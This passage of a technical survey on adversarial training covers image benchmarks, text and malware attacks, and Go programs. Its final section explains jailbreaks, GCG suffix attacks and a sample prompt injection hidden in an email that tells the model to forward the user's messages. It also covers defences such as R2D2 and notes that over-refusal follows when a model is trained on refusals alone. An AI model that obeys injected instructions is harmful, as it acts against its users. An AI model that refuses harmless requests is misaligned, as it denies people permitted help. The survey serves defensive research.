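These filters also hide the gradient, which is why PGD found few adversarial examples against the MNIST network even at an ℓ2 length of 4.5. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) explained in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* why this affects ℓ2 attacks in particular. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ attack within the training budget can't raise a black pixel above the threshold. An ℓ2 attack can, by concentrating its change on a few pixels, but PGD misses these changes because the loss stays flat until a pixel crosses the threshold.

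Tramèr and Boneh combined gradient-based attacks with ones that use only the network's predictions, and tested an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network at an ℓ2 budget of 2. Its accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network. They also tested an ℓ1 budget of 10, which limits the sum of all the changes. There, the ℓ∞-trained network had 12.1% accuracy and the ordinary one 12.4%. Mądry and colleagues say their network is still more robust to ℓ2 attacks than an ordinary one, but there was hardly any difference at these budgets.

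Robustness carried over between norms more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. A CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 had 16.4% accuracy under an ℓ1 attack that reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. A network trained on ℓ1 attacks had 53.4% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, compared with 71.0% for the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks. On MNIST, ℓ1 training gave 0.0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. Training against one norm therefore sometimes protects against another, but not reliably.

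### Other kinds of change

Rotations and shifts are harder still for ℓ∞-trained networks. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker shift each image by up to 3 pixels and rotate it by up to 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞-trained network had 8.9% accuracy and the ordinary one 5.9%. On MNIST, their accuracies were 0.2% and 0.0%.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for this problem, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Its original version uses 100 ImageNet classes and six attacks that the developer must not train on: an ℓ1 attack, an elastic warp, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The fog and snow are adversarial. For instance, the snow attack adjusts the intensity and direction of the flakes to mislead the model, and the resulting lighter flakes reduce the model's accuracy more than heavy random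 snowfall does.

A raw average would let the weakest attacks dominate, so the benchmark scores a model relative to what training can achieve. For each attack, it adds up the model's accuracy at six strengths, divides by the sum of the best accuracies reached by training on that very attack, and multiplies by 100. The overall score is the mean over the six attacks. The budgets in this table are on the 0–255 scale:

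| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

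Multi-step adversarial training helped against attacks not used in training, tripling the score at moderate budgets. But raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4 to 32 lowered the score on unforeseen attacks by about ten points while raising the ℓ∞ score by 16, so a researcher who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have picked the model that was less robust to unforeseen ones. Kang and colleagues think that training at large budgets fits the network to ℓ∞ changes and makes it less robust to other kinds.

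ℓ2 training did better, perhaps because it covers a wider variety of changes. For images of this size, an ℓ2 budget of 2,400 allows an even change of about 6 levels to every value, or much larger changes to a small part of the image. It improved the results against every unforeseen attack except fog. Even so, 50.7 is far below the scores of models trained on the attack they face, which were all above 80.

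*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training on elastic warps gave little protection against other changes and sometimes made a model more vulnerable to them. Training can also provide some protection without adversarial examples. AugMix, which blends random harmless alterations of each training image, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score against unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

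### The later version of ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rebuilt the benchmark under the same title, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. The new version has 19 attacks on the full ImageNet, eight of which count towards the main score. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that turns an image x and some hidden settings δ into an altered image. In the "wood" attack, for example, δ controls a pattern of concentric rings laid over the image. PGD searches for the δ that misleads the model most, limiting the size of δ rather than the change to the pixels. Developers are not allowed to train on the test attacks or block access to gradients.

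The UA2 score is the model's unweighted average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. A study with human participants checked that the objects were still recognisable at that strength.

| Model | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, budget 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
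| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | No adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | No adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

(The paper's tables disagree in places. Another of them gives DINOv2 27.7% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and a UA2 of 27.2%, though its eight accuracies average 27.7%, and lists ConvNeXt-base with a training budget of 8/255.)

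Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to between 10% and 14%, which is still poor, and lowered its clean accuracy by 20 points or more. Two larger models scored higher without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large misclassifies every image under the ℓ∞ attack but scores nearly twice as high on UA2 as the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50, and DINOv2, a vision transformer, has the highest score in the table. These models differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it does show that ℓ∞ robustness is a bad predictor of UA2.

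The models are also weak against different attacks, which the averages don't show. The ℓ∞-trained ViT-base kept 52.6% accuracy under the JPEG attack but only 8.1% under one that overlays coloured polygons. DINOv2 had 14.3% accuracy under the JPEG attack and 46.2% under the polygon attack.

### Training on several attacks at once

If a developer knows which kinds of attack to expect, the obvious response is to train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh attack each training image with every method on the list and then combine the results in one of two ways. With attacks A₁ to Aₙ, the loss is either

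(1/n) · Σ L(θ, Aᵢ(x), y)   or   max over i of L(θ, Aᵢ(x), y).

Averaging the losses trains the model on every attack, while taking the maximum trains it only on the attack that currently causes the highest loss for each image. The maximum matches an attacker who is free to choose among the attacks. If three attacks give losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0, the average is 0.8, while the worst-case version uses only the 2.0. With either method, the computation needed to generate the attacks grows with their number. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) describes stochastic adversarial training, which needs less computation because it picks one attack at random for each input.

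Tramèr and Boneh proved that no training method can succeed fully on some kinds of data. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, which are each slightly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has an average of 200 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

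An ℓ∞ attack that shifts every weak feature by 0.04 moves the sum from +200 to −200 but can't reverse the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. Each attack therefore leaves either the strong feature or the sum reliable, but the classifier has no information about which attack was used. A positive input after the ℓ∞ attack has a strong feature that usually equals +1 and weak features that lean negative, and so does a negative input after the ℓ1 attack. The two are statistically identical, so the average error over both attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

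Tramèr and Boneh point out that real images are more complicated, and the conflict was milder on them. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two pairs of attacks. In the last column, the attacker picks the more harmful attack for each image.

| Attack pair | Training | ℓ∞ | Other attack | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
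| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Both, averaged | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Both, worst one | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| ℓ∞ and rotation | ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| ℓ∞ and rotation | Rotation only | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ and rotation | Both, averaged | 67.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% |
| ℓ∞ and rotation | Both, worst one | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Training on both attacks was clearly the best option against an attacker who could choose between them. If the attacks had not conflicted, the last column could have reached 66.2% for the ℓ1 pair and 71.0% for the rotation pair, so combining them lowered the result by about five points. Training on the worst attack did slightly better than averaging, but the test used only 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

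Results on MNIST were much worse. Three networks, each trained on one attack, had 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy under the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks respectively, but the best network trained on all three had only 52.4% when the attacker could choose among them. Gradient masking was part of the cause. The network learned thresholds to resist the ℓ∞ attack, and these hid the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks use during training. One-step training fails in the same way, with the network reaching a low loss by weakening the attack, but here it happened with strong multi-step attacks.

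Training a network on two attacks separately does not expose it to mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh mixed attacks by splitting the budget, for example by applying half of the allowed rotation and half of the allowed ℓ∞ change to the same image. Accuracy of the worst-case-trained networks fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This is consistent with their proof that, for a linear classifier, such mixtures of norms are no stronger than the better of the two attacks.

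A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved on the worst-case strategy and reached 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together, up from 40.6% for earlier methods. But joint training barely helped against attacks not used in training. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the best score against unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

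In 2025, Wang and colleagues applied their weight-averaging method to this problem. They train one copy of a network on ℓ∞ attacks, another on ℓ2 attacks, and optionally a third on clean images, and average the weights. This is meant to let each copy use the settings that suit its own attack, whereas joint training forces one network to compromise at every step. They report a better balance between the two norms than earlier methods and good transfer to unseen perturbations.

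### Perceptual adversarial training

Instead of lengthening the list of attacks, a developer can enlarge the perturbation set itself. Laidlaw and colleagues' *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) starts from the set that arguably matters most, all changes that a person wouldn't notice. Nobody can write that set down, so the paper approximates it with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images. If φ(x) stands for the network's suitably scaled internal activations on image x, the set contains every x′ with

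‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ ε.

A slight warp can change many pixels by a lot while barely changing the activations. Such an image lies outside a small ℓ∞ ball but inside the perceptual set, so perceptual adversarial training can include it even if nobody anticipated warps. The method is otherwise ordinary min-max training, but searching for adversarial examples is harder because no simple clipping rule returns an image to the perceptual set.

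The paper concludes that LPIPS closely approximates human perception and that the resulting defences generalise to unforeseen attacks. But the approach covers only unnoticeable changes, so it leaves out visible ones that don't change what the object is, such as a sticker on a road sign or heavy snow. The protection also depends on the distance measure, and an attacker may find changes that people overlook but that have a large LPIPS distance.

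### Attacks built on robust models

A robust model can also help attackers who target other models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, collected 36 ImageNet architectures, each with ordinary training and with "free" adversarial training. They built adversarial images on four small models of each type and tried them on eight larger ones, using 2,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The attack, MIG, uses momentum and averages gradients over a series of images that brighten from black to the original. The table gives the average accuracy of the targets, so lower numbers mean that the attack transferred better:

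| Images built on | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained models | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Using adversarially trained source models lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 6 points and that of adversarially trained targets by 35. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models learn similar robust features, so an image that fools one tends to fool the others. They warn that widespread adversarial training could give attackers better source models. The attack budget of 16/255 may exaggerate the danger, since it is four times the usual test budget on ImageNet and well above what many robust models are trained for.

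This seems to contradict Tramèr and colleagues' 2017 result, in which adversarial images built on a model trained on one-step attacks transferred worse than images built on an ordinary model. Gradient masking probably explains the difference. Attacks built on a model with misleading gradients are weak against both that model and others, while attacks on a robust model have to change features that other models also use. Poor transfer from an adversarially trained model may therefore be a sign that the model is not robust.

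### Where simple training is weaker than PGD training

The common view that stronger training procedures are more robust to unseen attacks holds best when the new attack searches the same perturbation set more effectively. Against such attacks, simple training with plain FGSM fails at moderate perturbation budgets, while PGD training loses only a few points of accuracy. But FGSM training's weakness comes mainly from the attack used in training, not from mixing adversarial examples with clean data, since mixed training with a strong enough PGD attack can keep much of its robustness.

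An FGSM-trained network with 0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 also has 0% at 16/255, because the larger budget allows every attack that the smaller one does. On CIFAR-10, PGD training keeps an advantage just above its training budget, but the MNIST result shows that this advantage can disappear quickly as the budget increases.

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 contains every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, so the network that failed against those changes also fails at this ℓ2 budget. The fine-tuning experiments with DeepFool suggest a similar weakness at smaller ℓ2 budgets, because training on FGSM images sometimes made networks easier to fool with small changes. PGD training gives partial and uneven protection across norms.

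Both methods leave a model very vulnerable to rotations, weather and other changes that no norm describes well, and it is uncertain which method does better. Kang and colleagues trained every model on attacked images alone, using at least ten attack steps, so their experiment doesn't compare simple training with PGD training. Among their ℓ∞-trained models, those most robust to ℓ∞ attacks scored lower on unforeseen attacks than models trained with a quarter of the perturbation budget, so the stronger procedure may not do better.

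## Text, malware and Go, where gradient attacks do not apply directly

PGD can search for the most harmful snowfall or wood pattern because a small change in the attack's settings makes a small change in the loss. Words and program bytes can't be changed by small amounts, so an attacker has to choose among separate options, each of which must keep the text's correct label or the program's function. This search can be so slow that developers often generate adversarial examples once and add them to the training data.

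### Why PGD does not carry over

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. PGD can move those numbers by small amounts, but the result usually lies between words. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) points out that an embedding that fools a model may not correspond to any real word, so a model can be vulnerable to changes in its embeddings and still resist every change an attacker could type. Conversely, *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that training question-answering models on gradient-based attacks improved their ordinary accuracy but added little robustness to misleading sentences in the text.

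Changing one byte of a program can stop it from running. Many malware detectors also examine only a summary of a program's features, such as the libraries it uses. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) explains that an attacker generally can't convert altered features back into a working program, so FGSM and similar attacks can't be used directly on the program.

When an attack replaces words with synonyms, there are too many possible combinations to try them all. Ivgi and Berant (2021) studied such attacks in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*. An average film review in their data had 242 words, 97 of them replaceable with three or four synonyms each, which gives about 10⁶⁴ combinations. They let the attacker change at most 10% of the words, but that still leaves far too many combinations to list.

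### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. Changing a word can change the correct answer, so they left the paragraph alone and added a sentence to the end. Their attack, AddSent, works like this:

1. Change key words in the question, for example from "ABC" to "NBC" and from "domestic" to "foreign".
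2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, always using the same fake answer for each type.
3. Combine the two into a statement, such as "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

AddSent then tries up to five versions of the sentence on the model and keeps the most damaging one. Across sixteen published models, it lowered the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, from 75.4 to 36.4.

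Jia and Liang then retrained one of the models, BiDAF, on the original data plus one distracting sentence per question. They skipped the human editing because it would have been too expensive for the full training set. To test whether the protection was general, they also changed the attack, using different fake answers and putting the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph.

| Test paragraphs | F1, original training data | F1, distractors added |
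|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Altered AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining raised the model's score by 35.6 points on AddSent but by only 4.9 on the altered version. The altered attack was no harder for the original model, so the retrained model had mostly learned the pattern of the distractors. Jia and Liang suspect that it learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. They changed the distractor's position and the fake answers at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

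Renewing the attack would not have solved this, because AddSent always put its distractors at the end of the passage, even when it chose the ones most damaging to the retrained model. The training data needed distractors in other places, with other fake answers. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes a later attack, AddSent-Diverse, that varies the distractors to stop models from relying on their position or fake answers.

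### Synonyms chosen once or throughout training

For synonym attacks, Ivgi and Berant compared training on adversarial examples generated once with training on examples regenerated at every step. Both methods kept the clean texts in the training data.

They used two searches. One, the existing attack TextFooler, replaces words greedily. The other, their own best-first search, keeps a list of partly altered texts and always continues from the one whose correct label the model assigns the lowest probability, so it can return to an earlier text when further changes stop helping. Each search could run the model up to 1,000 times per example. They also tried adding random synonym replacements, which requires no search, and FreeLB, an existing method that takes gradient steps on the embeddings.

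The table shows robust accuracy for film reviews (IMDB) and yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (BoolQ). A text counts as robust only if neither search changes the model's correct prediction. Training time is for IMDB, relative to ordinary training.

| Examples added | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1× |
| FreeLB | 62.5% | 55.8% | 1.8× |
| Eight random variants per text | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8× |
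| TextFooler, made once | 49.0% | 61.5% | 56× |
| Best-first, made once | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60× |
| TextFooler, renewed | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58× |
| Best-first, renewed | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271× |

With TextFooler, regenerating the adversarial examples on every pass raised robust accuracy on IMDB by 18 points and added almost no training time. Part of this gain may come from variety, because the model sees a new version of each text on every pass instead of the same one. Training with one random variant per text, made without any attack, gave 50.3% on IMDB. Training with eight gave 60.9%, more than either search achieved with examples made once.

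Ivgi and Berant conclude that discrete searches greatly outperform FreeLB, which holds for searches repeated during training. On IMDB, however, FreeLB beat every method that generated its adversarial examples only once, and it used much less computation.

Training once on TextFooler examples also gave narrow protection. On IMDB, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 70.2% to 77.5% but lowered accuracy under random replacements from 73.1% to 67.7%. Training on renewed best-first examples gave the highest or joint-highest accuracy under all four attacks tested. It raised accuracy from 54.1% to 81.9% under one of them, a genetic algorithm that no model had trained on. But all four attacks choose from the same synonyms, so this gain shows protection only against a different search within the same perturbation set.

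Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 93.4% to 94.2%, unlike in most image experiments. The synonyms seem to have preserved the labels well, since graduate students classified 96% of the best-first reviews correctly, compared with 98% of the originals.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, avoided searching for attacks by training models to minimise an upper limit on the loss that any combination of word replacements could cause. These models were 75% accurate on attacked film reviews, compared with 35% for data augmentation and 8% for ordinary training. Ivgi and Berant note that these limits become too loose to be useful in transformers, the networks behind most current language models.

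### Twenty rounds of human-written examples

People can write adversarial examples that synonym substitution cannot produce. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) had people write examples that fooled a model, then retrained the model, and repeated this for three rounds. Models became more robust as the rounds progressed. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) extended this to 20 rounds. These examples are new sentences with their own labels, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense of altered inputs.

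The task was to decide whether a paragraph implies a given sentence. Wallace and colleagues used only ten paragraphs, so that a model could improve quickly. In each round, paid workers wrote 550 sentences and other workers checked the labels. Three separate groups of workers wrote under different conditions:

- One group saw no model.
- Another earned a bonus for fooling a model that stayed the same throughout.
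- The third earned a bonus for fooling a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

Researchers wrote a separate test of about 1,000 sentences on the same paragraphs, without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate on this test. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences written against the regularly updated model was best, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on sentences written against the fixed model scored in between. Human accuracy was 93.2%.

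The sentences written against the updated model were more varied, averaging 12.1 words instead of 10.1 and containing about 10% more distinct word pairs. Their labels were also harder to guess without the paragraph. A model given only the sentence guessed correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary sentences. This may explain the slow start, since a small set of difficult and varied examples is hard to learn from.

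Each of these sentences cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary one, but collecting fewer of them could still be a better use of the money. The advantage carried over to a newer model, ALBERT, though it shrank to 2.7 points (85.8% compared with 83.1%). But on two outside tests, including one designed to catch models that rely on word overlap, all the models did about equally well.

### Malware detectors that read raw bytes

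Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's bytes directly. Half of each batch was clean and half consisted of programs attacked with the current network as the target. They used three attacks that keep the program working:

- Kreuk adds bytes to the end of the file. It applies FGSM to the bytes' embeddings and replaces each result with the nearest real byte.
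- In-place replacement (IPR) swaps instructions for equivalents, such as subtracting −24 instead of adding 24.
- Displacement (Disp) moves blocks of code elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.

IPR and Disp also use gradients, but only to choose among changes already known to be safe. They keep a change if it moves the embedding in roughly the direction that raises the loss.

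The table shows how often each attack got malware past the detector (lower is better) and the share of unaltered malware the detector caught. The detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 0.1% of harmless programs. The Disp and IPR rows are averages over several lengths of training attack.

| Training attack | Disp succeeds | IPR succeeds | Kreuk succeeds | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
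| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Disp | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| IPR | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Kreuk | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

Training on one attack often helped against another, but unevenly. Disp and Kreuk both insert bytes optimised to mislead the detector, and training on either gave some protection against the other. IPR adds no such bytes, and training on it gave almost no protection against Kreuk. Training on all three gave good protection against each but lowered ordinary detection by five points. The model trained on all three also correctly classified 49% of programs altered by a separate collection of changes, such as renaming sections of the file, compared with 23% for the original model.

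Training on random changes helped much less for malware than it had for synonyms. Random displacements lowered Disp's success rate only from 90% to 78%, and random instruction swaps gave no protection against IPR. This may be because harmful byte changes are rarer than harmful synonyms, so random choices seldom find them.

Training with larger changes could also produce a worse detector. When Lucas and colleagues let the Kreuk attack used in training add up to 5% to the file size instead of 1%, the detector caught only 17% of unaltered malware, and all three attacks succeeded 94% of the time. Training with additions of 1% protected reasonably well against additions of up to 5%.

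Computing time was a major obstacle. A full IPR attack took an average of 4,424 seconds, and one pass through the training data needed 220,000 attacked programs, or about 31 years of computing. Lucas and colleagues limited the training attacks to 1 to 10 rounds, made the code up to 16 times faster and ran it on more than 140 parallel workers, which cut one pass to between one and ten days. Training on these shorter attacks still gave strong protection against test attacks of up to 200 rounds.

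They also tried Greedy-training, which changes the most influential bytes without keeping the program functional. It lowered the success rates of all three attacks, but only to between 22% and 67%, and the detector caught just 86% of unaltered malware. A follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, revisits this idea to reduce the computation.

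Two papers also support training on attacked malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that adding correctly labelled attacked programs reduced evasion on both datasets it tested, though many of these programs fool only weaker detectors. *REPLICANT* (2026) trains an attacker by trial and error and collects the successful programs it produces along the way. Detectors trained on these programs were also robust to an unseen attacker, more so than detectors trained on programs from attacks optimised one at a time. The paper attributes this to the wider variety of attack paths, which fits the results for training on all three attacks.

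### Go programs and new opponents

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, and computers now play it far better than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker that reliably beats KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, even though the attacker loses to amateur human players. In what is known as the cyclic attack, it lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo misjudges the danger.

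The attacker can change the board only by playing legal moves. It trains by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it can run but whose gradients it can't compute. KataGo's strength depends on how many "visits" its search makes before each move, and it is superhuman from about 64 visits. The original attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions from the cyclic attack as the starting points for 0.08% of its training games. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent, and the rest were ordinary games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the resulting networks never lost to the original attacker. They then trained new attackers against those networks.

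They also tried a more thorough defence of their own, which ran for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and in the rest it played itself to preserve its general skill. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits.

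| KataGo's training | New attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained, cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained, cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |

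The gift attack, which was new, gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it to recapture. The developer added positions from both December attackers to the training data in early 2024, but Tseng and colleagues still beat the May network with a larger ring.

Nine rounds of training made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but almost never won at 4,096. The last attacker in the series took about a quarter as much computation to train as the defended network, and it still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

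All the attackers in the nine rounds used cyclic attacks that differed in details such as the size and location of the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them almost one by one. Changing the type of neural network didn't help either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, and a cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

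### When variety and renewal help

Training on varied adversarial examples helps when the variety covers what an attacker can change. Jia and Liang's distractors used thousands of different sentences but always appeared in the same place, and a model trained on them was easy to fool when they were placed elsewhere. Training a malware detector on three kinds of attack protected it against a much wider range of attacks than training on instruction swaps alone.

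Generating new attacks during training helps most when the search can reach the whole perturbation set. Synonym replacement comes close, because the list of allowed changes is fixed and the best-first search can backtrack. In Go, each attacker in the nine rounds started from the previous one, which probably kept the series close to strategies it had already found. The guarantee for repeated retraining requires a search that finds the attacker's best option, and none of these searches is certain to find it.

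The results also differ partly because some tests were harder than others. Wallace and colleagues used a fixed set of questions, and Lucas and colleagues mostly tested the finished detector with the same attacks they had used in training. Only Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers to beat the finished defence. The text and malware models might look much weaker under a test like that.

Tseng and colleagues still think that training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect it, because defending against any fixed attack takes relatively little computation. The bottleneck is finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as training the defender over their nine rounds.

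## Language models trained on attack prompts

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the chatbot answer anyway. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. Developers can train models against both much as they do against altered images, but the attacked inputs, the labels and the clean data are all different.

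For jailbreaks, the adversarial examples are harmful requests designed to get past the model's refusals, and each is labeled with a refusal. The clean data are ordinary conversations with helpful answers. For prompt injections, the label is the answer the model should give if the injected text were absent. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages, the correct response is still a summary.

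Clean data matter more in jailbreak training than in image training. A set of attacked images covers every class, so a model trained on it still has to tell the classes apart. The correct response to every attacked prompt is to refuse, so a model can get them all right by refusing everything. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone quickly makes a model refuse harmless requests too. This over-refusal is the counterpart of lost clean accuracy in image models.

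### Fine-tuning on a fixed set of prompts

Jain and colleagues did not generate attacks during training because finding a single strong attack prompt could take hours, even on several graphics processors (GPUs). They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-7B on mostly harmless instructions. In the mixed runs, they drew 20% of the examples from a stored collection of harmful prompts written by people, with a standard refusal as the label.

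They then tested the models with GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a request. GCG uses gradients to search for a string that makes a harmful answer likely. In the table, Alpaca is LLaMA after ordinary instruction training, and AlpacaEval measures the quality of answers to harmless instructions.

| Starting model | Harmful prompts in training | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers, GCG | AlpacaEval |
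|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | None | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| Alpaca | 20% | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

Training on the stored prompts gave essentially no protection against GCG, but this is a weak test of fixed attack sets. None of those prompts came from GCG, and the models barely learned to refuse plain harmful requests, so an attack had little refusal behaviour to break.

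Jain and colleagues also tried training the model away from the harmful answers in the collection. When 20% of the prompts were harmful, the model responded to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". Lowering the share to 10% and then 5% did not help, because the model kept repeating a single token.

A fixed set can do better if the model already refuses most harmful requests. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-instruct on stored harmful requests, each paired with a refusal for the model to learn and a harmful answer for it to avoid. They also penalised changes in the model's predictions on ordinary conversations, which probably helped prevent a similar breakdown. Averaged over six tests, one of which used the plain harmful request, the share of harmful answers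 fell from 19.6% to 6.0%. However, one attack's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3%.

### Renewing the prompts by search

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours along with a training method called R2D2, which keeps updating its attack prompts as the model changes. It works like this:

1. Start with a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the harmful text it should produce.
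2. Pick eight prompts at random and improve each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Update the model on these prompts and on ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the prompts stay varied.

The update in step 3 adds three losses. If the model gives the harmful text a probability p and a fixed refusal a probability q, the first two are

−log(1 − p) and −log q.

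The first loss term pushes the model away from the harmful text. It is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1. The second pushes the model towards the refusal, and the third is the ordinary training loss on the conversations.

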